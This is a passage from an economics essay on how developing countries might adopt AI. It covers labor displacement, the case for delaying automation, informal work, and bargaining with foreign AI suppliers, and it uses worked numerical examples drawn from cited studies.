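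The comparison with the 1970s fits only partly. Economists then objected to imported machinery because it used too much capital and too little labor. Firms can now rent AI, so the objection about capital has weakened, but the objection about labor remains. The direction of research may also matter less than it did in 2020, because one general-purpose model can help a teacher plan lessons or replace a clerk. A firm that buys access to a model largely decides how many workers to use with it, whereas a loom's designers settled how many weavers it needed.

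Poor fit with local conditions remains a problem for AI, much as it is for seeds. The World Bank describes an AI tool in Nigeria that recommended far too many laboratory tests because it was trained on medical data from high-income countries. The Bank therefore thinks that most developing countries will gain more from adapting AI than from adopting it unchanged. Developers can fine-tune an open-weight model on local languages, laws and medical practice, as with Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia. Software also has to reach people who cannot read or do not own a smartphone, which may mean voice calls to basic phones.

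Adaptation of this kind can create work as well as improve the answers. Suppose a region has one radiologist, who can read 20,000 chest X-rays a year. If AI lets technicians do the first reading and pass on one image in ten, the same radiologist can support 200,000 X-rays. At 10,000 images per technician, the region needs 20 technicians. Here, AI takes over part of an expert's job and creates work for people with less training. This gain depends on unmet demand and on somebody paying the technicians. In the customer-support center described earlier, the number of calls was fixed, so higher productivity meant fewer agents.

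The Indian government prefers small models for different reasons, which its finance ministry's economists set out in *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of India's Economic Survey for 2025–26. Frontier models need advanced chips, which other countries restrict, and large amounts of power, water and finance, which Indian households and factories also need. Start-ups, universities and public agencies could afford to build small models for specific jobs, and hospitals or government departments could use them without sending data elsewhere. The chapter's examples include thermal imaging to screen for breast cancer in southern India, portable devices to detect oral cancer in the east, and landslide warnings in the Himalayas.

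The economists tested the alternative by simulating how Indian data centers might expand over ten years. In the basic version, firms were short of finance at first and then short of chips for most of the period. With easier credit and higher Indian demand, firms ran into the chip shortage sooner. The economists describe the simulation as a stress test rather than a forecast, and its result follows partly from their assumption that India gets a small and uncertain share of the world's chips. It still supports their view that cheap loans alone would not give India enough computing power for large models.

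Small models save capital, electricity and foreign currency, which are good reasons to prefer them, but these savings do not make them labor-using. A small model that sorts invoices replaces a clerk just as a large one does, and at a lower cost. Schumacher could treat cheap equipment and more jobs as the same goal because each of his $100 workplaces had a worker in it, but with AI the two goals can conflict. The chapter addresses employment separately, by recommending that India pace the spread of AI and use it to assist workers.

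The same distinction applies to cheap foreign models. In *Appropriate Technology for the Digital Age* (2025), the Thai diplomat Chanitnat Yankittikul presents the Chinese company DeepSeek as a modern case of appropriate technology, because others can adapt its models and they reportedly cost less than $6 million to develop, against an estimated $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. DeepSeek fits Kaplinsky's 2009 prediction that China and India would become the main sources of innovation for poor customers, and that companies would supply it for profit where charities had struggled. Its low price makes AI affordable both for clinics that could not pay for it before and for employers who want fewer clerks.

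### More jobs and more unemployment

Labor-intensive techniques can also fail to reduce unemployment. *Employment, output and the choice of techniques. The trade-off revisited* (1987) analyzes an economy with a modern sector, a traditional sector and urban unemployment. Under what it calls quite reasonable conditions, choosing a labor-intensive technology increases urban unemployment.

The usual explanation for such results comes from a model that John Harris and Michael Todaro published in 1970. Town jobs pay more than farming, so people move to town until the average income there, counting the unemployed, falls to the level of farm income. Suppose a farm worker gets $300 a year and a town job pays $450. People keep arriving until only two-thirds of the town's workforce has a job. A town with 1,000 jobs then has 1,500 workers, 500 of them unemployed. If factories switch to a technique that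 creates another 1,000 jobs, 1,500 more people arrive and the number of unemployed rises to 1,000.

The result depends on how farm income changes as people leave. In Lewis's example, the people who stay have more to share when someone leaves. If farm income rose to $400 as people left, only 2,250 workers would compete for the 2,000 town jobs, and unemployment would fall to 250. This is consistent with the 1987 paper's finding that the trade-off depends on the existing technology in agriculture.

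The labor-intensive technique can still be the better choice even if it raises unemployment. If each migrant's departure costs $100 in farm output, and each new job attracts one and a half migrants, the shadow wage rises from $100 to $150. At that wage, the hand-molded block works costs $12,000 a year and the original machine works costs $19,500, so the planner should still prefer the hand technique. But the additional unemployed people are worse off, and this calculation leaves out the housing and services they need in town.

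Schumacher proposed creating workplaces where people already lived. In the model, raising farm and village incomes makes towns less attractive. An AI adviser for farmers or village shopkeepers would do this if it worked well, whereas an AI assistant for call-center agents would only raise or lower the demand for workers in towns.

### When AI costs less than a low wage

A more serious objection is that AI may become cheaper than even very low-paid workers. Suppose a clerk earns $200 a month and answers 1,000 customer queries in that time, so each answer costs 20 cents. If an AI service costs 40 cents a query, the firm keeps the clerk. If the AI price falls 13-fold, to about 3 cents, the AI is cheaper than any clerk who handles the same number of queries and earns more than about $31 a month.

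The 13-fold figure is an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of roughly how much the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, has been falling each year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, September 2026). Some costs have fallen faster. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

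Epoch AI's estimate holds the quality of the answers fixed. A firm gets the whole saving only if last year's quality is still good enough for its customers and it switches to a cheaper model of that quality. A firm that needs the best model available may see its bill fall much less. The firm's own costs of installing and checking the AI do not fall 13-fold a year either. The table divides the original 40 cents between the model's fee and these other costs in different ways, and applies the fall only to the fee.

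| Model fee per query | Other costs per query | Total after the fee falls 13-fold | Monthly wage above which AI is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | none | 3.1 cents | $31 |
| 30 cents | 10 cents | 12.3 cents | $123 |
| 20 cents | 20 cents | 21.5 cents | $215 |

In the last row, the clerk earning $200 keeps the job. Another 13-fold fall in the model's price would lower the threshold only to about $201, because almost all the remaining cost comes from other things. Low wages can therefore still protect jobs where systems are hard to connect or mistakes are expensive, but they give little protection where a firm can use a ready-made service with few changes.

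Here too a country can lose when a firm gains by replacing a clerk, because the clerk's shadow wage may be below the wage paid. If a replaced clerk would find only casual work that adds $60 a month to national output, the government would be right to favor the clerk in the second row, where the AI costs $123 a month. In the first row the AI costs $31, so the country gains by replacing the clerk, provided the casual work is available. Once the full cost of AI falls below the shadow wage, the old argument for labor-intensive techniques no longer applies to that task.

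Giving the clerk an AI assistant does not necessarily help. If the assistant costs 3.1 cents a query and lets the clerk answer 1,500 queries a month, each answer costs about 16.4 cents, which is less than the original 20 cents but more than five times the cost of AI working alone. Augmentation is a stable alternative to automation only where the AI cannot do the whole job. A community nurse with an AI adviser still has to examine the patient and give the injection, so cheaper AI makes her visits more useful without giving the clinic a substitute for her. AI can answer routine queries without a clerk, so low wages in a labor-abundant country only delay the automation of that work.

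## The case for delaying automation

Delaying automation can be valuable even if it happens eventually. Some officials and economists think the order and speed of adoption matter more than the choice of AI system. Software that harms a country with no other work for its displaced clerks could benefit the same country ten years later, if they could find other work by then.

### Jobs and records first

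In *Developing economies should not rush AI automation* (2026), Mark-Alexandre Doumba, Gabon's minister of digital economy and innovation, fears that AI in customer support, logistics, finance and government offices will remove some of Africa's formal jobs before others appear. He calls this "premature automation," an idea he took from premature deindustrialization, the economist Dani Rodrik's term for the loss of factory jobs in poor countries before manufacturing has grown as far as it could. About 12 million young Africans start looking for work each year, and only 3 million of them find formal jobs.

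Doumba also thinks that many governments keep records too poor for software to act on. Suppose a welfare registry omits 100,000 of a country's 1 million eligible families. A clerk can accept a paper certificate from an unlisted family, but an automated system with no appeal procedure would turn away all 100,000. Doumba writes that automated systems have excluded eligible people in this way, though he names no country. He wants governments to digitize and connect their records before they automate decisions, and to use single-sector trials to set the pace.

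The argument about records is the stronger of the two. The 9 million young people who miss out on formal jobs each year miss out mostly for reasons that predate AI, and delaying AI would not employ them. Doumba's example of a successful latecomer, Brazil's public payment system Pix, supports building infrastructure first, but not delaying automation.

### How fast a country can absorb displaced workers

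In India's Economic Survey, the finance ministry's economists argue that AI makes capital more productive relative to labor, mainly in office work, which gives firms reason to cut routine service jobs. They warn that rapid adoption could raise output but displace people faster than the economy can reabsorb them, while delay could leave firms stuck at low productivity. To set the pace, they propose an AI Economic Council that would sort uses into "deploy now," "pilot" and "defer," and work with firms on a ten-year forecast of which jobs and regions AI will affect.

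A numerical example shows how much the pace of automation can matter. Suppose AI can replace 100,000 clerks, who each produce $1,500 a year, at a cost of $1,000 per clerk paid to a foreign supplier. At the end of each year, other employers can hire 20,000 of the displaced clerks, who again produce $1,500 each. Displaced clerks produce nothing until they are rehired. The table gives the change in national income compared with no automation.

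| When firms replace the clerks | Years 1–5 | Years 6–10 | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in year 1 | −$200 million | +$250 million | +$50 million |
| 20,000 a year from year 1 | $0 | +$250 million | +$250 million |
| All in year 6, other hiring unchanged | $0 | −$200 million | −$200 million |
| All in year 6, when other employers can hire 100,000 a year | $0 | +$100 million | +$100 million |

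In the first two rows, displaced clerks do the same amount of new work, because other employers hire no faster when more people are waiting for jobs. Replacing everyone at once costs $200 million more in AI fees for work that idle clerks could have kept doing. If hiring does not improve, delaying the whole change only postpones the loss.

Cheaper AI weakens this argument. If the service cost $100 a year per clerk instead of $1,000, the gap between the first two rows would shrink from $200 million to $20 million. But the clerks would wait just as long, so the case for a slower pace would rest almost entirely on how the wait affects them.

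Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, modeled an economy in which displaced workers are slow to find new occupations and cannot borrow enough to live on meanwhile. Suppose automation costs a worker $100 now and brings the same worker $120 in five years. A worker who could borrow the $100 at 3 percent interest would repay $116 and come out ahead, but at a moneylender's 30 percent the debt would grow to $371. Beraja and Zorzi found that firms automate too quickly because they ignore this early loss of income, and that a government should slow them down even if it does not care about inequality. Slower automation raised welfare by 4 percent in their simulation, and the gains were still important when the government provided generous social insurance. Credit usually costs more in poor countries and social insurance is less generous, which should make the problem worse there, although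 the gain from slowing automation may not be 4 percent.

Lehr and Restrepo (2022), in *Optimal Gradualism*, reached a similar conclusion about temporary taxes on trade and technology. They applied their formulas to Colombia's opening to trade in 1990 and found that the government should have opened the economy more gradually.

### A model of cheaper AI and informal work

In the example, displaced clerks wait for another job, but in most poor countries they would be more likely to sell food or drive a taxi without a contract. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) simulates this shift into informal work for a typical Latin American economy.

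Formal firms in the model use machinery, workers and imported AI to make goods for export and the domestic market. Informal firms make goods and services for local buyers with labor alone, and each additional worker adds less output than the one before. Workers move freely between the two sectors, so both pay the same wage. The country can borrow abroad, but lenders charge more as its debt grows.

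Formal firms combine AI (*M*) and workers (*L*) into a single input, *Z*:

*Z* = [0.1*M*^ρ + 0.9*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When AI becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, firms use about σ percent more AI per worker, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Their spending on AI therefore rises relative to wages if σ is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Nobody has measured σ for AI in Latin America, so Montes-Rojas and colleagues used indirect evidence on occupations to choose 1.5 for AI that substitutes for workers and 0.8 for AI that complements them. They set informal work at half of employment and assumed that lenders respond strongly to debt, with a 1 percent rise in foreign debt adding about half a percentage point to the quarterly interest rate.

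In the next simulation, the world price of AI falls by 1 percent and then recovers slowly. When σ is 1.5, formal firms use more AI and fewer workers, and the displaced workers move into informal jobs. Formal output grows because costs have fallen, and households spend part of the extra income on informal goods, whose prices rise. Wages therefore rise in both sectors. The country also pays off some foreign debt, so its risk premium and interest rate fall. Firms invest more in machinery, which gradually restores some demand for formal workers.

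When σ is 0.8, formal employment rises from the start. The table gives total changes over 20 quarters, in thousandths of the model's units.

| Response to a 1 percent fall in AI's price | AI substitutes (σ = 1.5) | AI complements (σ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal employment | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Informal employment | +0.5 to +0.6 | +1.1 to +1.3 |
| Real wage | +4.5 | +16.6 to +16.7 |
| Foreign debt | −0.1 | −0.2 |

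In the model, cheaper AI reduces formal employment only if σ is above about 1.35, because growth in output and machinery offsets moderate substitution. This threshold rises to about 1.88 if households switch easily between formal and informal goods, and may be lower if they need both together. Montes-Rojas and colleagues give a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6 for σ, so the model's results don't establish whether cheaper AI would reduce formal employment.

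The result for foreign debt is less secure than the result for jobs. Montes-Rojas and colleagues explain the fall in debt at σ = 1.5 partly by a smaller bill for imported AI. But their demand equation implies a larger bill, since wages rise, formal employment barely changes and firms spend more on AI relative to wages. Any fall in debt therefore has to come from higher formal output. They also treat the same variable as bonds that households own in one equation and as money that the country owes in another. They warn that debt could rise temporarily in countries whose exports respond weakly. Debt would rise more sharply if managers adopted AI for reasons other than a lower price, and formal employment would also fall sharply if AI substituted for workers. This scenario is the model's clearest support for Doumba, because the country would pay for the imports without the benefit of cheaper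 production.

The model has a serious gap as a test of delay. It assumes that displaced workers find informal work at once and at the same wage, which leaves out the long wait for work that worries India's economists. The method is also better suited to small changes. If AI's price fell 13-fold and wages stayed the same, formal firms with σ at 1.5 would spend 3.6 times as much on AI relative to wages, a change far outside the range of a 1 percent experiment.

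### When the price of cheap labor falls

Montes-Rojas and colleagues also hold the price of the country's exports constant. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) examines what happens when automation elsewhere lowers that price. In its model, a poor country exports simple goods made with labor, and richer countries combine them with capital. If capital receives a share α of world income and *k* is the world's capital per worker, the poor country earns (1 − α)*k*^α for each worker's exports.

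Automation raises α, capital's share of income. Suppose capital per worker, *k*, is 3 and α rises from 0.4 to 0.5. World output per worker rises 12 percent, from 1.55 to 1.73, so firms adopt the new technology. The poor country's earnings per worker fall 7 percent, from 0.93 to 0.87. Later growth in capital could reverse this loss, and an increase of about 16 percent would be enough. But if land or natural resources are scarce, their owners may take the gains and leave workers permanently worse off.

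Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that exporting cheap factory goods, which brought jobs, foreign currency and know-how to East Asia, will no longer work as a strategy on its own. They recommend that poor countries steer adoption toward technologies that use labor, and apply AI to farming, health care and education, rather than wait. In their model, the poor country's loss comes from automation in rich countries, so delaying its own adoption would not prevent it.

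### What delay costs

The case for delaying automation is weakest for exporters. Suppose a call center with 1,000 agents charges foreign clients $1 a call, and rivals that use AI cut their price to 60 cents. The center would keep 500 agents if it automated half its calls and matched the price, but none if the government forbade automation and the clients left. Employment data would be needed to show whether this is already happening to exported office work.

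*Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) distinguishes exporters from firms that sell at home. An exporter that uses foreign AI agents can expand and earn the foreign currency to pay for them. If an accounting firm with local customers uses them, it adds to the country's imports but not its exports. Delay is therefore easier to defend in local services than in export industries. The paper also finds that falling export prices can push wages down to the lowest level workers will accept, after which paid hours shrink.

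Even there, delay keeps prices higher for customers. Levy Yeyati shows that cheaper AI can let residents consume more while the country's income falls, because local services cost less. Delay can be worse for patients. In the earlier example of a region with one radiologist, each year of delay would leave 180,000 chest X-rays unread without saving anyone's job. In *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), a report by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, analysts also consider wider adoption and its consequences the more immediate concern for India.

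Delay may also protect people who are already better off. In the studies Montes-Rojas and colleagues review, formal and educated workers in Latin America are more exposed to AI, as are women and the young. Between 2 and 5 percent of the region's jobs face a serious risk of automation, while 8 to 14 percent could become more productive. A rule that protected bank clerks would make street vendors pay part of the cost through higher fees. But vendors could also be worse off if laid-off clerks began competing with them. In the model, a 10 percent larger informal workforce lowers what an extra informal worker produces by about 3 percent, unless demand also grows.

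According to *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of online freelancing in Kenya, low pay already slows automation, so some delay happens without any policy. A government that added its own delay would mainly protect work that AI can already do cheaply and reliably enough to replace people, which is also where customers would lose the most from waiting.

### When delay would be worthwhile

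The case for delay is strongest in services that local people already provide and sell mainly at home, and where workers would struggle to find other work. Delay gives those workers more time, and the country loses no export contracts. A country can also end a delay more easily than it can rebuild a profession. Levy Yeyati warns that once local skills decline, returning to human work becomes more expensive, and foreign suppliers can charge more when contracts come up for renewal.

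The delay also needs an end date tied to something that will improve. In India, that could plausibly be demand for care workers. The country's Economic Survey projects that the ratio of dependents to working-age people will double within a decade, which will increase the need for nurses and carers for the elderly. If training places opened now, the government could let firms automate back-office work as each group of trainees graduated. If it protected the clerks but trained nobody, the same loss would come five years later, as in the third row of the table.

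Any tax on automation should probably be highest at the beginning. *Optimal Gradualism* supports a temporary tax, and the theory in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* suggests that the best tax on robots may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows. Whether governments can enforce limits on automation, as some tried to do with office computers, is a separate problem.

The case for delay is harder to apply in Africa, because Doumba's figures give no date by which the labor market could absorb displaced workers. If 9 million more people miss out on formal work each year, waiting for that point could delay automation indefinitely, and patients and farmers would go without useful services in the meantime. His condition about records is easier to apply. A ministry can check how many eligible families its registry omits, and let software decide claims once that number is small and families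 can appeal.

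## The case for limiting dependence on foreign suppliers

A ministry that has organized its records still has to buy its software, usually from a foreign company. Some economists and officials worry more about the terms of that purchase than its timing. They ask how much of the gain leaves the country and whether local people could still do the work if the terms got worse. Economists in the 1970s asked the same questions about imported machinery and know-how.

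### Royalties, tied inputs and lost skills

Relying on foreigners is not a problem in itself. The UN trade and development secretariat's *Technological Dependence* (UNCTAD, 1976) gives the example of Britain buying French wine while France buys British whisky. Technology was different because nearly all of it flowed one way. Developing countries had granted only 6 percent of the 3.5 million patents that existed in 1972. Their own nationals held fewer than one in six of those, or less than 1 percent of the world total.

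The price of technology depended on bargaining. A company with a patent or a secret process might be the only seller, and it could write conditions into the license as well as charge a royalty. Suppose a medicine factory sells $1 million of tablets a year and pays a 5 percent royalty, or $50,000. If the license also requires it to buy ingredients from the licensor for $400,000, when they would sell for $320,000 on the open market, the factory pays a hidden charge of $80,000, which is more than the royalty. If the license forbids exports as well, the factory cannot earn the foreign currency to pay for the royalty or the ingredients.

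Payments for foreign technology could take a large part of a country's export earnings. Hamdani and Mahmood, in *Analytics of the Technology Transfer Cost Issue*, cite an estimate that Pakistan paid $102 million a year for foreign technology in 1965–70, almost 16 percent of what it earned from exports. The estimate covers patented knowledge and technical services but leaves out profits sent home and overpriced inputs.

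Frances Stewart was also concerned about learning, which her World Bank paper *International technology transfer* (1979) discusses alongside cost and suitability. According to UNCTAD, the scarcest skills in poor countries were practical ones that people learn on the job. More university places would not supply them, and many scientists were already emigrating because they had too little to do at home. Tanzania's textile mills, for example, acquired the basic skills of running imported machines between 1960 and 1980 but little engineering or product design, according to a study cited in *Towards a revised framework*, a review on the United Nations University's website.

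Several governments responded by regulating contracts with foreign suppliers. Colombia reviewed 395 contracts between 1967 and 1971, rejected 61 and renegotiated the rest, which cut royalties by 40 percent, or $8 million a year. After South Korea relaxed its controls in 1978, payments rose sharply while the flow of technology stayed the same.

India's experience was less encouraging, because European suppliers responded to limits on payment by sending less. One said that an Indian buyer had received drawings and specifications but no "know how", "let alone 'know why'". The findings are compatible, because the Korean comparison measures how much technology arrived, while the Indian studies examine how much of the underlying knowledge came with it. A government can reduce suppliers' monopoly profit by limiting payments, but if the limits are too strict, suppliers withhold the teaching it most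 wanted.

By the time of Stewart's *North-South and South-South* (1992), the question had become how much technology to import, in which industries and at what price. She considered South Korea the most successful importer, but saw social, cultural and environmental damage even there.

### How the supplier prices an AI agent

Levy Yeyati, an economist at Universidad Torcuato Di Tella and the Inter-American Development Bank, applies the bargaining argument to AI. In his model, firms can give some of their tasks to AI agents that they rent from a foreign supplier. The supplier and the buyer split the saving over a human worker. Leaving out taxes, the price of a task is

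*P* = *ζ* · (*w*/*h*) + (1 − *ζ*) · *c*

A person who earns an hourly wage *w* and completes *h* tasks an hour costs *w*/*h* per task. The supplier charges its own cost per task, *c*, plus a share *ζ* (zeta) of the saving, *w*/*h* − *c*. If a task costs $1 with a person and costs the supplier 10 cents with an agent, a supplier that keeps 15% of the saving charges 23.5 cents, and one that keeps 66% charges 69.4 cents.

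The price stays above *ζ* times the human cost, however cheap the agent becomes to run. A supplier whose share *ζ* is one half will always charge more than 50 cents for a task that a person does for a dollar.

### Why local services and exporters differ

The model economy has three sectors. The first produces tradable goods and services, which it can export at a world price, and the second provides local services such as accounting. Both can use agents. The third consists of work that only people can do, such as personal care. Wages fall until somebody hires the displaced workers, but not below the least that people will accept for an hour's work. Once wages reach that floor, further displacement leaves people without paid hours.

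The country does not borrow, so it has to pay for agents out of its tradable output. National income *E* is then

*E* = (1 − *μ*ₜ) · *Y*ₜ / (*γ*ₜ + *γ*ₙ · *μ*ₙ)

*Y*ₜ is tradable output. The two *μ* terms are the shares of revenue that tradable firms (*t*) and local service firms (*n*) pay to foreign suppliers, and the *γ* terms are the shares of income that residents spend on tradables and local services.

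Suppose tradable output is 100, and residents spend 40 percent of their income on tradables, 35 percent on local services and the rest on human-only work. Without AI agents, income is 100/0.4, or 250. If local services start paying 10 percent of their revenue to foreign AI suppliers, income falls to about 230. Residents now buy 92 of tradables, and the other 8 pays for the agents. Income falls by 20 although the AI bill is only 8, because people who lose income also spend less at local businesses.

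Suppose exporters use the agents instead and pay 10 percent of their revenue to foreign suppliers. Income stays at 250 if their output grows by 11 percent. This is possible because agents lower exporters' costs, and exporters in the model can sell any amount at the world price. If both sectors pay 10 percent, tradable output has to grow by about 21 percent to keep income at 250.

At the wage floor, more agent use in local services always lowers income if suppliers' costs stay the same. But local services also become cheaper, so Levy Yeyati calculates a second measure, value added at constant prices. This is what the country produces minus the agents it imports, both valued at fixed prices. It can rise if agents are cheap enough. The table gives the highest agent price, as a fraction of the human cost, at which a little more agent use still raises value added.

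| Country | Local services | Tradables |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.145 | 0.659 |
| Mexico | 0.174 | 0.451 |

The same figures are also limits on the supplier's share, because the price always exceeds that share of the human cost. In Brazil, if the supplier keeps more than about 0.15 of the saving, further use in local services causes a loss at any running cost. The limit for exporters is about 0.66. Even with a share of 0.10, a running cost of 10 cents brings the agent's price to 19 cents for each dollar of human work, which is too much for Brazilian local services. At a running cost of 2 cents, the price is 11.8 cents and value added rises.

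Firms do not take these limits into account. At 50 cents a task, an accounting office that serves local clients halves the cost of the work by signing a contract, but the contract reduces value added. The same contract raises value added when a Brazilian exporter signs it but lowers it when a Mexican exporter does, because 50 cents is above Mexico's limit for tradables.

Levy Yeyati did not estimate where Brazil or Mexico stands today. His spending and income shares come from 2014 national accounts, which predate generative AI. He has no data on how many tasks agents have taken over, what they cost suppliers to run or how much of the saving suppliers keep. The limit for local services ranges from about 0.14 to 0.30 under reasonable changes to how he classified industries and measured labor income. Mexico's lower limit for exporters also depends on an accounting measure of profits that may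 understate how easily its factories can expand.

The wage floor matters more than any of these numbers. If displaced workers all find other paid work, cost-saving agents raise value added in both sectors. There is reason to expect a floor in poor countries because, as Lewis argued, farm families will not move to town for less than they already consume. But a displaced clerk who goes back to the farm or sells food on the street still produces something, so the loss in a country with much informal work is probably smaller than the model implies.

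### When the contract comes up for renewal

A firm's bargaining position depends on what it would cost to go back to human workers, and that cost can rise. In the second part of Levy Yeyati's model, skill decays each year and people rebuild it by doing the work. When agents do more of the work, fewer people practice it, and the remaining workers become slower.

Suppose the supplier captures half the savings from using the agent, a person does the task for $1, and the agent costs 10 cents to run. The price in the first contract is 55 cents. By renewal, bookkeepers are out of practice and need twice as long, so the human work now costs $2. The new price is $1.05, more than the human work originally cost. Even if the agent's running cost has fallen to 1 cent, the price is still just over $1.

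The total bill may not show the price increase. In the model, firms spend a fixed share of their revenue on these tasks, so when the price nearly doubles, they buy about half as much work for the same money. An early discount can also mask the increase, because suppliers that compete hard enough for the first contract may give up in advance what they expect to gain at renewal, though the model does not assume that they will.

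No single firm can prevent the loss of local skills, because all employers draw on the same pool of skilled workers. Suppose a government buys 100,000 of these tasks a year and has people do a fifth of them. That costs an extra $9,000 a year at the first contract's price. If a fifth is enough practice to keep a person's cost at $1 per task, the government pays $64,000 a year after renewal instead of $105,000. Nobody knows whether a fifth is enough, and the share needed would differ between bookkeeping and medicine. The calculation also assumes that the buyer has no other supplier. If a rival offers the same work for 40 cents per task, including the cost of switching, the price cannot rise above 40 cents however far local skills decline.

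### A monopolist with two fees

Levy Yeyati takes the supplier's share as given, but Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, analyze a foreign monopolist that sets prices and can charge each firm a fixed access fee plus a usage fee for each unit of work. All its customers sell within the country, so no export earnings offset the payments to the monopolist.

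The monopolist can charge a firm no more for AI than the price above which the firm would do better without it. Athey and Scott Morton call this limit the adoption frontier, and it depends on wages. When a firm's rivals adopt AI, the people they lay off will work for less, which makes producing without AI cheaper and lowers what the monopolist can charge. The monopolist usually sets its prices at the frontier, leaving firms almost indifferent between AI and people.

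Suppose a product costs a firm $10 a unit to make without AI, or $4 of skilled labor plus a usage fee with AI. With no access fee, the supplier can charge up to $6 a unit for usage. If the government caps that fee at $5, the unit cost falls to $9. But if firms sell at 25 percent above unit cost and have other fixed costs of $100,000 a year, the supplier can add an access fee of about $52,000 before any firm would give up AI. If customers spend the same total, a third fewer firms can then cover their costs. Athey and Scott Morton therefore recommend regulating both fees, much as Colombia's reviewers looked for tied inputs as well as royalties.

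In this model, unskilled workers lose wages when firms adopt AI, and then lose purchasing power when the fee for using it rises. Each firm either uses AI or does not, so a slightly higher fee raises the product's price without bringing back any jobs. By contrast, economists usually expect a higher price for labor-saving equipment to help the workers it replaces, because some employers go back to hiring.

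A tax can recover some of the supplier's profit. Under Levy Yeyati's pricing rule, a 20 percent tax on the 55-cent task raises about 9 cents, of which the supplier bears about 8 by lowering its price. This assumes that the supplier bargains with each buyer. A company with one worldwide price list would have little reason to cut its price for a small country, so the local buyer would pay the tax.

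### A foreign fee in the two-technique example

A foreign fee also weakens the surplus argument for the most productive technique. In the earlier example of Dobb's case, technique B left a larger surplus than the labor-intensive technique A, so it grew faster and eventually overtook A. Suppose B now needs a foreign AI service that charges a yearly fee for each worker, while A does not. In the table, income is output minus the fee.

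| Fee per worker | Share of B's surplus | B's yearly growth | Year B's income passes A's | Year B employs more people than A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40% | 7 | 22 |
| 1 | 5% | 38% | 9 | 27 |
| 2.5 | 12.5% | 35% | 16 | 43 |
| 4 | 20% | 32% | 43 | 106 |
| 5 | 25% | 30% | never | never |

At a fee of 5, B and A grow at the same rate, so B never catches up from its smaller start. Above 5, B falls further behind every year. Dobb's own rule therefore selects A at a fee of 5 or more. The fee does so much harm because it comes entirely out of the surplus, which is the only source of growth in the example. A manager would not see it as ruinous, since 5 is only a fifth of what each worker produces.

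The timing of a fee increase can make this worse. Suppose a planner chose B when the fee was 1, and the supplier raised it to 6 ten years later. The choice would have been right at the start, but by the time the fee rose, the country might have few people left who could run A.

### What imported inputs add, and what competition takes away

A fee for a foreign service harms growth only when it exceeds what the service adds. The 25 that each worker produces with technique B already includes that contribution. If a better service costs 6 but raises output per worker from 25 to 33, B's surplus after the fee is 440 and it grows by 44 percent a year, faster than it did with no fee.

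Imported inputs have often helped local firms introduce new products and raise productivity. In *Imported Intermediate Inputs and Domestic Product Growth*, Goldberg, Khandelwal, Pavcnik and colleagues (2010) estimated that lower input tariffs accounted for 31 percent of the new products Indian firms introduced. In *Imported Inputs and Productivity*, Halpern, Koren and Szeidl (2015) attributed a quarter of Hungary's productivity growth from 1993 to 2002 to imported inputs. Both studies concern goods such as components and materials, which factory workers then process, whereas a foreign AI agent that completes the whole task leaves less work for local people.

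The other reply is that suppliers compete, and the record of the 1970s and 1980s supports it. The dependency writers described 1950 well, when American companies were almost the only source of modern technology, but they applied that description for too long. Europe and Japan recovered from the Second World War, and Soviet and East European suppliers weakened the hold of international steel and drug companies in India. According to *Towards a revised framework*, very few of the British companies that sold technology to India were monopolists, and two-thirds had 500 employees or fewer.

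The price of AI has fallen much faster than royalties ever did, which suggests that suppliers do not yet keep most of the savings. It is unclear whether this will last. *Concentrating Intelligence*, a working paper from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, finds fierce competition among the leading developers of large models, but also economies of scale that may push the market toward fewer companies. Athey and Scott Morton add that global suppliers may not adapt their products for small countries, which would leave those countries with less choice than the world market offers.

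Competition also works only if buyers can tell good products from bad ones. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia over the past decade, although researchers have identified 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. The audit count is not limited to foreign systems, but a ministry that cannot test a product has little basis for demanding a lower price or choosing a rival.

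### India's warning about passive consumption

India's Economic Survey, written by the finance ministry's economists, concludes that "passive consumption" of AI is the riskiest position a country can take. It warns that a few countries may set the technology's direction, standards and prices while most others only use it. Because the leading models are proprietary, users cannot see when a supplier changes how a model behaves. The Survey also predicts that governments will use AI in diplomacy as they already use semiconductors and critical minerals, which could limit India's foreign policy even if no supplier cut off service.

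The Survey recommends using what India has to offer foreign companies rather than pursuing self-sufficiency, which it describes as neither feasible nor efficient. More than a billion people in India have a broadband connection, and developers want human-produced data. Under the Survey's proposal, data could still leave the country, but large companies would keep a copy in India for regulators. Those that earn a lot from Indian data would also contribute in return, with options such as adapting models to local needs, paying for research or sharing computing power. In UNCTAD's terms, this would turn one-sided dependence into something closer to the mutual dependence of the wine and whisky trade.

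The claim about passive consumption is a judgment, since the Survey does not compare that risk with others. Levy Yeyati's results suggest a narrower claim. An Indian exporter who rents foreign AI agents and wins more orders is consuming AI, but may still earn the country more than the agents cost. The danger is greatest where firms sell only at home, the AI supplier has no close rival, and the people who used to do the work have stopped practicing it.

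India's bargaining plan is also of limited use elsewhere. Gabon has about 2.5 million people, so it cannot offer developers a billion users. It could negotiate jointly with its neighbors, as Colombia's contract reviewers might have done, or insist on contracts that let it take its data to another supplier. Either would cost far less than building its own model. The right to move its data would help even if the first supplier never raised its price, because a customer who can leave usually gets better service.

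## Do efficient labor-using techniques exist?

The positions described so far assume that a poor country has efficient techniques to choose between. Eckaus came to doubt this, but other economists priced the alternatives industry by industry and found many that were worth using. With AI, the labor-using option is now often a person with modest training who uses an AI assistant, and only a trial can show whether this produces good enough work.

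### The test a technique has to pass

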